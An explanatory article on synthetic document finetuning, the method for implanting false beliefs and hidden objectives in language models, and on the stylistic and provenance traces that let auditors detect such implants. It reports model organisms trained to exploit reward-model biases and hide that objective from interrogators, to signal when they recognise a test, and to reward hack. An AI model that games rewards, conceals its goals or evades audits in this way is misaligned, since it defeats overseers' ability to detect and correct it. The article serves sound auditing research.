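# Stylistic and provenance signatures of synthetic documents used to implant beliefs and objectives in language models

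## How synthetic documents implant a belief or an objective

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) changes what a language model treats as true. Researchers choose a claim, have one language model write thousands of documents that take the claim for granted, and train another model on those documents as though they were ordinary web text. They use the method mainly to build test models with a known false belief or hidden objective, which other people or automated agents then try to uncover. These attempts often succeed, partly because of the documents rather than the belief. The documents resemble one another because they all come from one description, and they usually enter training in a single block, after everything else.

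A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant using sample answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights based on a score for each answer. Finetuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much finetuning uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen and learn a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices.

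A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual property, so that they can test methods on it. Auditors need such models because, when they find no hidden objective in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether it has none or they missed it. With a model organism, the researchers can check the audit's result against the property they trained into the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if one of its ten final guesses named the behaviour.

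Half of these models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, and half from sample conversations in which the assistant displays it. The document-trained models were easier to audit. It is therefore unclear whether a successful audit shows that the auditor's method can find hidden objectives or only that it can detect training on synthetic documents.

### From one description to forty thousand documents

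The usual method comes from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), which added a revision step to a pipeline from two earlier studies. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further and implanted 24 false claims, normally one per model, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta. One of the claims is that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F (232°C), whereas most recipes call for about 350°F (177°C).

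The process starts with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. The cake claim therefore comes with related details: in the same world, bakers use frozen butter and put a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract into the batter, along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. A false sentence alone would leave too many questions open. For example, if gravity fell off with the cube of distance (another of the 24 claims), the year might have a different length, or some mechanism might preserve it. The universe context can answer such questions in advance, so that the documents do not contradict each other.

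The researchers derive key facts from the universe context. These are short statements that summarise the belief. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms document types in which the fact might naturally appear, such as news articles, textbooks or academic papers. It then produces more specific document ideas within each type. For the oven temperature, a type might be a trade newsletter, and an idea might be a column on why a certain bakery replaced its ovens. The model then writes one or more full documents for each idea. Wang and colleagues give it the complete universe context at every step because they found that documents that contradict the context implant the belief less well.

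Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of this branching by keeping the corpus at 40,000 documents and varying the number of distinct prompts used to generate it. At the low end, a single prompt produced only paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on questions where the claim matters only indirectly.

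In the last writing step, the language model criticises each draft and rewrites it. This removes placeholders such as "[Name here]" and stray statements of the true fact. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened the belief, but corrected this in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so revision had been repairing unusually bad documents. With the bug fixed, revision helped more modestly. It helps mainly by making the documents consistent with the universe context, and how realistic they look matters much less.

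Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for the cake claim and for each of the others. Generating each set with Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, costs about $80. Most claims need fewer documents, since belief typically appears between 2,000 and 10,000. The larger number helps mainly with claims that are implausible to the model.

Before training, the researchers put a document tag, the string DOCTAG, in front of every synthetic document. Ordinary next-token training on a document with tokens x₁, x₂, … minimises the loss

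L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that actually follows. With a tag d in front, the loss becomes

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | d, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum still runs over the document's own tokens only. The tag is part of the context for every prediction, but training never rewards the model for producing the tag itself.

The tag counters a side effect of narrow training. When every document in a corpus turns to cakes within a few words, the model can easily lower its loss by making cakes more probable everywhere, and it then brings them up in answer to distantly related questions. Because cakes follow the tag, the model can learn to expect them there and absorb the content without becoming more likely to raise the subject in general. Slocum and colleagues also mix in an equal number of ordinary pages from C4, a public collection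 of web text. Both measures reduce unprompted mentions, the tag more than the web text, and the tag also makes it harder to get the model to name what its recent training was about. Even with both, the final models mention the implanted topic somewhat more often than the original model does.

The model is trained on the 40,000 synthetic and 40,000 web documents with the ordinary next-token objective, using an adapter of rank 64 (the rank is the width of the adapter's thin matrices, which measures how large a change they can express). Wang and colleagues usually make one pass over the documents and have used between 10,000 and 80,000 of them. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct has already finished both pretraining and post-training, so it is being trained on text that resembles pretraining data at a stage when a model would normally get no more of it.

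After training, the model behaves in many respects as if it believes the claim. Wang and colleagues use "belief" loosely to mean behaviour consistent with a fact across a wide range of contexts, and the tests follow that definition. In one test, the model makes a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. In a published example, the cake model bases its estimate on 450°F. Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, received the same implant. In one trace, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

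However, the cake claim is one that Slocum and colleagues call egregious, and implanting such claims gives uneven results. A model implanted with the belief that gravity follows an inverse-cube law uses that law to solve physics problems, but can identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserts it. Implanted beliefs about plausible recent events are much more robust. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents teach a model true news from after its training about as effectively as real articles with the same number of tokens.

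### How the pipeline narrows the text

The variety in the pipeline's documents is in their setting. This is easy to count in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a model that signals when it recognises a test but doesn't discuss this in its reasoning. Their universe context describes a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.

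The team extracted 11 key facts from this description. For each fact the generating model, GPT-4.1, listed 75 document types, and for each type 40 ideas:

11 × 75 × 40 = 33,000 ideas.

It then wrote a random number of documents, from one to ten, for each idea. The corpus came to 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens, an average of five documents per idea and almost 15,000 per key fact.

A blog post and an academic paper about the section sign differ in layout and vocabulary, and two ideas for blog posts may differ in plot. But all 33,000 ideas restate the same 11 facts about the same company and the same family of models, and a single language model wrote them all. Adding more document types and ideas creates new settings but no new facts, so each fact recurs more often.

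Donnelly and colleagues left out the document tag because they wanted the behaviour to appear across many kinds of input, which the tag is meant to prevent. Model organisms built with nearly the same pipeline can therefore differ a good deal in how readily the implant shows, and an audit result for one may not hold for another.

### From a belief to an objective

Synthetic documents can implant an objective when they are about the behaviour of language models. This is less obvious than implanting a false belief about cakes, which changes answers about cakes, because an objective should affect behaviour across many subjects. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using two corpora about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Reward hacking means obtaining a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One corpus, of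 149.9 million tokens, describes Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other, of 92.3 million tokens, describes Claude as never doing it. Both corpora discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it.

Training on the descriptions alone had a real but modest effect on behaviour. A pretrained Haiku model hacked in 4.1% of responses before this training, in 7.2% after the first corpus and in 2.9% after the second. One of the other models in the experiment did not show the increase after the first corpus, and Hu and colleagues could not explain why. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program, but the other effects persisted in weaker form.

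In many organisms, an invented identity strengthens the link. AuditBench's SDF models are trained on 40,000 documents for each behaviour. These documents report fictional evaluations in which evaluators observe the behaviour in an assistant named PRISM-4. A system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) later identifies the model as PRISM-4 but does not mention the behaviour. The model has learned what PRISM-4 does and behaves the same way. Donnelly and colleagues use the X100 name similarly, although their organism also produces the section sign on many test questions without such a prompt.

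The most elaborate case is a model organism with the objective of exploiting errors in reward models. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, so that developers can train an assistant on its scores instead of on human ratings. If the reward model is biased, for example by scoring answers higher when they end with a film recommendation, the assistant can learn to exploit the bias even when this makes its answers worse for the user. Four human teams investigated the first version of this organism in an auditing game in 2025. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it that December on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the model and its training data. The build has three stages.

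The model first trains on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour answers that give a country's population in parentheses, write numbers with needless decimals, recommend films or encourage people to vote. After this stage the model knows about reward models but does not yet consistently act on that knowledge.

The next stage trains the model to act on the biases. The team sampled several answers to each of a large set of ordinary prompts and scored each answer by how many of the biases relevant to the prompt it satisfied. They then paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. The original organism learned this behaviour through supervised examples and reinforcement learning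 instead.

The team left five biases out of the preference data, and the model began to exploit those as well. It could have learned of them only from the documents. This is the main evidence that the training installed something like an objective, because separately trained habits would not extend to biases that no preference pair had covered. When the team trained only on high-scoring answers, instead of comparing them with low-scoring ones, the model generalised less well to the held-out biases.

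The final stage trains the model to conceal its objective. Before this stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to explain its behaviour. In one published exchange, the model attributed its odd habits to reward-model biases and cited an Oxford study of them. The team collected such confessions, paired them with answers that revealed nothing, and ran DPO again. Confession rates fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew what the model was hiding. Concealment fits the objective because one of the documented biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in this kind of training might shape a model's behaviour.

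The replication post calls its document stage mid-training. In commercial model development, mid-training comes after the main pretraining and before the model learns to be an assistant. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, put synthetic documents at that point to improve how a model generalises from later alignment training, so such documents now have uses beyond test models. The replication only simulates mid-training, because it trains a model that is already an assistant on the documents, though two more training stages follow. It also omits the document tag, which was meant to keep the original organism from revealing its goal when sampled from an empty prompt.

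### What an auditor may have to work with

The methods available for an audit depend on what the auditor may inspect or modify. A customer can use only a chat window. An outside researcher studying an open-weight model has its weights and often an earlier version, but seldom the training data. The developer can have access to all of these.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Chat only | Set a system prompt, ask questions, hold long conversations |
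| Control over the raw text input | Write the start of the model's answer, have it continue plain text, or have it write the user's next message |
| Weights | Read the activations (the internal values the model computes on its way to an output) and alter them |
| Weights and an earlier checkpoint | Run both versions on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other |
| Training data | Search for passages that could have caused a behaviour; with the weights as well, estimate which documents raised the probability of a given output |

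AuditBench gave the investigator chat access by default and one additional tool at a time, which let Sheshadri and colleagues compare what each tool added. The investigator did not have the training documents, so the results measure what an investigator can learn from the model, not how quickly someone with those documents would find the cause.

### Two kinds of signature

An auditor might recognise an SDF implant by traces from two sources. A stylistic signature is a regularity in the wording, format or tone of the synthetic documents that ordinary text lacks. Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more frequent in their documents than in web text, because the generating model tended to present each false claim as unexpected but true. As a result, asking a model trained on these documents whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implant.

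A provenance signature depends on where the documents came from and on when and how they entered training. The single block at the end of training is one example, and the separate adapter that holds everything the model learned from that block is another. The document tag is also a provenance signature, because researchers attach it to every document from this source, whatever its wording.

A corpus can have the stylistic signature without the provenance signature, or the reverse. If someone took 40,000 real pages from cookbooks, changed only the oven temperature, and trained a finished assistant on them, the style would be that of human cookery writers, but the provenance signature would remain in full. Scattering the 40,000 synthetic documents throughout pretraining would leave their style as odd as before, but an auditor would find no late block of documents and no adapter.

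The implanted claim itself is neither a stylistic nor a provenance signature. An auditor who happens to ask a model about oven temperatures and gets the answer "450°F" has found the belief without using any trace of how it was implanted, and would have found it the same way in a model that learned it from inaccurate cookbooks.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could separate implanted falsehoods from facts the model had learned normally. A probe might do so merely by detecting that a statement came from synthetic text or late in training. To keep either cue from distinguishing true from false, they used the same pipeline to implant 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones. When they removed the true implants, the probe more easily identified false claims about events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, as expected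 if it had begun to rely on those cues. Even then, some of the most plausible claims still passed as ordinary knowledge.

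## What makes the documents resemble one another

All the documents in an SDF corpus assert the same claim, but they also share many features unrelated to it. They reuse the same names for invented experts and the same adjectives to praise unrelated discoveries. An auditor can look for these features without knowing the claim.

### Recurring names

The easiest mark to spot is the name of an invented person. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found 439,000 occurrences of "Sarah Chen" in their synthetic documents. News articles and reports quote experts, and when the prompt doesn't supply any, the generating model tends to invent the same few people each time.

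*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) reports how often another of these people, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appears in the documents for five unrelated claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted. She appears in 56.0% of the documents about the approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS, 52.9% of those about a supposed custom among programmers, 43.2% of those about Roman concrete and 24.6% of those about a Kansas referendum, but in only 0.5% of the cake documents. A search for her name would therefore have exposed four of the five corpora at once.

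The names that models invent differ between model families and even between versions of one model. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked each of a series of models 30 times for a fictional expert. Claude Sonnet 4 named the expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. Elena Rodriguez appeared in 16% of the answers from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and in none from the versions released from late September onwards. A recurring name is therefore only a rough clue to which model wrote a corpus and when. For example, Brzozowski and colleagues attribute Rodriguez to Claude Sonnet, but Slocum and colleagues report using the smaller Haiku 3.5 for most of their experiments.

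Some names also come in pairs. When asked for two scientists, Sonnet 4 gave Elena Vasquez together with Marcus Chen in 23% of answers. Brzozowski and Chung describe such rates as far above chance, but the excess for this model is small. Vasquez appeared in 60% of the answers and Chen in 30%, so they would appear together in 18% if the names were chosen independently. The link looks stronger in Opus 4, where the pair appeared in 20% of answers against an expected 10%, but there were only 30 answers, so the pair appeared six times when three would be expected by chance. Even so, a pair is a better clue that documents are synthetic than a single name is. Real people have these names, but it would be odd for both to appear in many articles on unrelated subjects.

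### Invented evidence and stock phrases

Invented institutions and studies often come from the universe context instead. One of the 24 claims is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context credits the discovery to a Dr. Elena Marconi in 2018, and describes an Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute that analysed 14 million trades and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions became 23% more accurate. Because this description accompanies every request, the same institute and figures can recur throughout the corpus. An auditor can use how widely a name recurs to infer its source. A name that recurs within one subject, like Marconi, may come from the universe context, while one that recurs across several, like Rodriguez, probably comes from the generating model.

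Certain phrases also recur across subjects. Models trained on the documents about the ALS drug, the programmers' custom and Roman concrete all tend to produce the figure 47%, although the three subjects are unrelated. Brzozowski and colleagues also found "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" used as stock words in the output of models trained on all five sets. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the trained models, not from a count in the documents. However, the Fibonacci context does call Marconi's research "groundbreaking". In six paragraphs it also uses the construction "not X, but Y" twice, as in the claim that firms adopt the theory "not for mystical reasons, but because" traders really behave this way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) lists a close variant of this construction among the phrases that language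 models use far more often than people do.

The most directly measured similarity is the use of words of surprise, which Slocum and colleagues found far more often in the synthetic documents than in web text. A likely reason is that the generating model has learned the usual answer. If most recipes in its training data give 350°F and it has to write a news story in which bakers use 450°F, the obvious angle is that the experts have overturned common practice. Some universe contexts also encourage this tone. The one for the Kansas referendum, for instance, reports turnout at "unexpected levels" in rural counties. A probe that separates implanted falsehoods from other knowledge seems to rely on the same emphasis on surprise.

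Unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]" are a cruder signature, which appears when the generating model writes a template instead of a finished document. An auditor will mostly find them in corpora whose builders skipped the revision step. They are easy to search for, but genuine web pages also contain letter templates with the same brackets, so an auditor has to read each match.

Finally, the documents state the claim much more openly than real text would. Slocum and colleagues note that many documents begin with the false claim. Writers seldom announce what their readers already take for granted. A real cake recipe, for example, gives the oven temperature without explaining that professional bakers endorse it.

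Simpler pipelines put the claim directly into the request. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses a prompt for a three-to-five-paragraph document explaining that language models add type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code if and only if AI researchers are evaluating them. The prompt also includes instructions to be as creative as possible and vary the tone, but every call includes the same request for creativity, and the prompt specifies no content beyond the claim.

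### Why the documents converge

The generating model normally writes each document in a separate call, without seeing the others. It has no way to avoid a name because it has already used that name ten thousand times. Suppose that a document needs an expert and that the model picks the name n with probability p(n). Two documents written independently will then share the name with probability

Σₙ p(n)².

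If one favourite has a probability of one half, the sum is at least a quarter, however many rarer names the model could have used. Mozo Quesada and colleagues estimate this quantity from counts. With N characters in a set of stories, of whom cₙ have the name n, the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name is

Σₙ cₙ(cₙ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Researchers tested 20 models on short stories in four languages. When the models chose names freely, the chance averaged 7.3%, and a model's most common name went to more than a fifth of its characters.

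The resemblance is a case of mode collapse, a model's tendency to repeat a few outputs although it could produce many others. Much of it comes from post-training, because people who compare answers tend to prefer the familiar one, and preference training then makes typical answers more likely. Research reviewed by Mozo Quesada and colleagues finds that most of the loss of variety occurs at this stage and that training on sample answers preserves more variety. Particular training documents can also determine which outputs recur. In another study that Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite, Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

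Random sampling does not restore the lost variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), each model answered the same open-ended query 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness. For 79% of queries, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction in an embedding space (defined below). An SDF pipeline does much the same thing when it writes several documents from one idea. Donnelly and colleagues generated an average of five documents per idea. Documents from the same idea shared the whole prompt and differed only by chance.

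Nested prompts make the documents more varied, but only in the choices that the prompts specify. A document idea such as a trade-newsletter column about a bakery that replaced its ovens specifies the format and the plot. It leaves open the name of the expert, the percentage by which sales rose and the tone of the opening sentence, and the generating model fills these in with its usual choices. This explains how the name Rodriguez could appear in more than half of the documents in a corpus whose document types and ideas were deliberately varied. A language model also generates the types and ideas, and it produces some more often than others.

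Using a single model to generate the documents also gives them a consistent style. Sun, Yin and colleagues tested how recognisable such styles are in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave five assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which of them had written each answer. It was right for 97.1% of answers it had not seen before, compared with 20% for guessing. The classifier drew on characteristic phrases, and the answers also differed in meaning.

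*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in verse. Across 1.1 million poems from 16 models, each model repeatedly used a small set of words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs. The set varied with the model's family and size and with the prompt. All the models could also produce many rarer choices, so a limited vocabulary does not explain the repetition.

Even if a builder used several models to hide the style of any one of them, the documents would still be less varied than web text, because answers from different models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* reports average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between such answers. This is compatible with the classifier's success, since two assistants can give nearly the same advice about an oven while differing reliably in how they introduce it.

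The shared universe context also makes the documents resemble one another, because documents that agree about the supporting details also repeat them. Unlike the other causes, this one has an effect that builders want.

### Measuring the resemblance

An auditor with the training text can put numbers on these impressions. The simplest measure compares sequences of words. Split each document into all its runs of, say, three consecutive words, and call the resulting sets A and B. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two sets together:

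J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Take two invented passages:

- "Dr. Sarah Chen found that cakes bake best at 450 degrees."
- "In Lyon, Dr. Sarah Chen showed that cakes bake best at 450 degrees."

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the first has 11 words and 9 three-word runs, and the second has 13 words and 11 runs. They share six runs: "dr sarah chen", "that cakes bake", "cakes bake best", "bake best at", "best at 450" and "at 450 degrees". Together they contain 9 + 11 − 6 = 14 different runs, so the similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43.

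If the second passage is reworded as "An oven at 450 degrees gives the finest sponge, according to Dr. Sarah Chen," it has 12 runs and shares only "at 450 degrees" and "dr sarah chen" with the first. The similarity falls to 2/19, or about 0.11, although the expert and the claim are the same. Jaccard similarity is good at finding copies and light edits but poor at finding paraphrases. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) uses it to find duplicates in samples of a million documents, with a threshold of 0.6. It applies the same test to real documents for comparison, which matters because the web also contains many copies. Most documents from an SDF pipeline would probably not be counted as duplicates by such a test. They resemble one another in short shared runs, so an auditor learns more by listing the runs that recur in many documents than by scoring pairs.

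Embeddings can catch the paraphrase. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The auditor averages it over all pairs of documents. For 40,000 documents that is about 800 million pairs, but there is a shortcut. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, and s is the sum of all n vectors, the average over pairs equals

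(‖s‖² − n) / (n(n − 1)),

so one pass through the corpus is enough.

However, a high average similarity may only reflect a shared topic, since any collection of pages about cakes will score high. The auditor needs real cookery pages as a comparison, and only the excess over their score counts. The average can also miss features that a reader would easily notice. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues steered their models away from overused names, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* likewise warns that measures of self-similarity can obscure a model's distinctive vocabulary.

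For names and stock phrases, it is better to count words and compare the counts with a reference corpus. If f(w) is the number of times a word w occurs per million words, its over-representation is

f(w) in the synthetic documents / f(w) in the reference corpus.

Adding a small constant to both frequencies prevents division by zero when a word is missing from the reference. The same comparison works for names. In the French stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied, the models named 16.6% of characters Leo, about 24 times the name's 0.7% share of children in the French register. Real-life popularity does not explain most of the models' favourite names. In the other three languages, none of the five most common character names was among the five most common in the corresponding register.

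The results of this measure depend on the reference text. Compared with general web text, the cake documents will overuse "surprisingly", but also "oven". Using cookery pages as the reference would remove most of the excess of "oven". An auditor with several suspicious clusters of documents on different subjects can instead look for words that are over-represented across them, as "Rodriguez" is in four of the five corpora above.

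The age of the reference matters too, because machine-written text has spread across the web. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, an open research repository, that cite nonexistent journals, and Elena Vasquez is their most frequently listed author. An older reference such as C4 avoids this contamination, but an auditor who uses it will flag almost any machine-written text, including harmless synthetic data that a developer added to teach mathematics. The measures can show that a group of documents probably came from a language model working from similar prompts, but not that their claims are false.

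### Why the marks stay in the documents

Builders could reduce most of these marks with some effort. Whether they do depends on what they test, and experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that testing only for belief gives them little reason to.

In one experiment they started from poor documents, which contradicted the universe context in places, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders. They had Claude revise these documents, prioritizing consistency, directness or realism in different runs. In another experiment they changed the apparent authority of the sources in their finished corpus. They also tried putting warnings at the top of every document, and one of these warnings described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". The table includes the experiment described earlier on the number of prompts.

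| Change to the documents | Effect on the implanted belief |
|---|---|
| Remove contradictions with the universe context | Much stronger |
| Support the claim more clearly and directly | Much stronger |
| Make the documents look more realistic | Much smaller effect |
| Use famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all | No difference |
| Replace technical language with everyday language | Weaker on some tests |
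| Warn that the document is synthetic and false | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for others |
| Use more distinct prompts for the same number of documents | Little change on direct questions, much better on indirect ones |

The changes that most help implant a belief are direct support, which means stating the claim repeatedly, and consistency, which means repeating the same supporting details. Both also make the corpus easier to recognise. Realism would make the documents harder to pick out, but it does little to strengthen the belief. The belief takes hold equally well when Dr. Rodriguez is replaced with a well-known scientist or when the experts are left out.

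The result for everyday language is harder to interpret. The belief weakened most on a test in which the model sees the true and false universe contexts side by side and chooses the more likely one. Those contexts are technical, and the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the weakening may have little to do with authority.

Training on synthetic documents can change a model's beliefs even when the model can recognize them as synthetic. Before training, Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents for many of the claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. Training on them still changed its beliefs. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may not assess realism during training, or may do so without this affecting what it learns.

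Even the revision step does not reliably remove the signs of machine writing. Claude 4 Sonnet judged revised documents more likely to be synthetic than the drafts. A second round of revision leaves the implanted belief unchanged or slightly weaker.

Variety is the only property in the table that both strengthens the implant, at least on indirect questions, and makes documents less alike. But a builder can strengthen the implant with new document types and plots while keeping the same names and stock phrases. For plausible claims, a cheaper option is to train several times on a much smaller corpus, which reduces variety. With the amount of training held constant, Slocum and colleagues could substantially cut the number of distinct documents without weakening belief in such claims. Belief in egregious claims weakened more. With 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000, belief in the programmers'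 custom fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.

A builder who only wants a strong implant therefore has little reason to remove these marks and some reason to add more. Builders of model organisms for auditing also need organisms that auditors can't easily identify from the documents, since those would make poor tests. Slocum and colleagues therefore advise them to check that the generating model does not present the claims as surprising. Repeated names need a separate fix, and banning the most common ones is not enough because models then overuse new ones.

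## Finding the implant by searching the training data

Builders have little reason to remove the marks from their documents, so an auditor who has the finetuning set can search it for them. The 2025 auditing game suggests that searching the data helps a great deal. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams identified the hidden objective, relying heavily on samples of the training data, while the team without access to the data failed. This is weak evidence because only one team lacked access, and it may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

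### From an odd answer to a hypothesis

The open replication of that game's model illustrates how a search might go. In a transcript Sheshadri and colleagues published with it, the model explains photosynthesis, gives its efficiency as 3.5% "or roughly 1:28 odds", and ends by recommending documentaries. Suppose an auditor finds this answer odd and has the documents from the first stage of training, mixed with an equal number of web pages.

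The auditor first needs a query. Searching for the model's own words, such as "1:28" or the title of a documentary, would probably not find the documents, because they describe general habits and the model made up this instance. Words that describe the habit, such as "odds" or "recommend films", are more promising.

Keyword search works best when the behaviour involves a rare term. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers released all its training data, refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A search for "iPhone 13" in the finetuning data turned up several examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details of the phone. The model had learned to refuse questions that mention the product instead of requests for confidential information.

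A first query can also lead to better ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began when ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later searched GPT-5.5's finetuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so someone still has to read the matches to judge them.

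If the auditor can't guess the wording, searching by meaning may help. A program embeds the query and every document, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity to the query. The query "assistants that suggest films for no reason" can match a document about "unprompted movie recommendations". Such a search favours texts about a property over texts that have it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop" to find a text that was stuck in a loop, but got one that discusses such loops. This is a fault for most dataset work, but it suits a search for synthetic documents that describe a behaviour.

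Clustering needs no query. An algorithm such as k-means sorts the document vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each document is close to its group's average. Web pages cover many subjects, while the synthetic documents should fall into one large group or a few neighbouring ones. The auditor then compares the words in a suspicious group with those in a reference corpus to find invented names and stock phrases, and reads some of the group's documents.

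In the example, the documents all report that reward models favour film recommendations, needless decimals and so on. The hypothesis about the objective is that the model has not only learned about reward models but also does whatever it believes they favour. To test this, the auditor can pick a bias that the documents mention but the model hasn't yet shown, such as encouraging people to vote, and write prompts that give it the opportunity. If the model shows the bias and the version from before finetuning doesn't, the hypothesis has correctly predicted a new behaviour.

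### Why an isolated set gives so much away

The following calculation uses assumed inputs. Let the finetuning set contain 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, let a certain phrase appear in 30% of the synthetic documents, and let the same phrase appear in one web document in a million. The synthetic documents then contain it

0.30 × 40,000 = 12,000 times,

counting each document once. If all 80,000 documents were ordinary web text, the expected number would be

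80,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.08,

so the phrase is over-represented by a factor of

12,000 / 0.08 = 150,000.

The counts for Dr. Elena Rodriguez show that 30% is realistic for a favourite name. The background rate is more of a guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the phrase were a thousand times more common on the web, the auditor would expect 80 occurrences and find 12,000, which is still 150 times the expected number.

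Most of this advantage comes from the set being isolated from the pretraining data. The same 12,000 documents would be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus with billions of documents, but here they are 15% of what the auditor has to examine. The auditor may not even need to search. A random sample of 20 documents from this set will contain about ten synthetic ones, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a million. If the builder used a document tag, searching for it separates the synthetic half from the rest exactly.

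Knowing that the model was trained on this set last also helps the auditor. Anything the finetuned model does that the earlier checkpoint doesn't must result from this training, so the auditor can ignore the trillions of tokens that came before.

An implant is harder to find in a developer's real finetuning data. Tülu 3's data has about 940,000 examples from many sources, and only 220 of them, roughly one in 4,300, teach the model who made it. Those 220 were enough to make Tülu 3 sometimes claim that Ai2, its developer, had also made other companies' models. A random sample of 20 examples would almost certainly include none of the 220. Murray and colleagues could still find them because they started from the model's behaviour.

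### Automating the comparison

Murray and colleagues automated this method of tracing a behaviour back to training data in a tool called TURF. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". The tool embeds these descriptions and groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Murray and colleagues found that using short descriptions kept subject and style separate, which embedding whole prompts did not.

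TURF starts from a faulty answer. One language model describes the answer without being told what is wrong with it, and a second picks the descriptions most responsible for the fault. TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts which clusters recur among the corresponding prompts. When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code in reply to elaborately worded questions, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts in the cluster for formal and elaborate vocabulary. One such word, "elucidate", occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset.

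Such counts show only a correlation, so the team also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3 tends to deny true statements about inventions, for example that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contains about 250 examples that correctly reject false statements about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Removing these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples that accept true statements about inventions.

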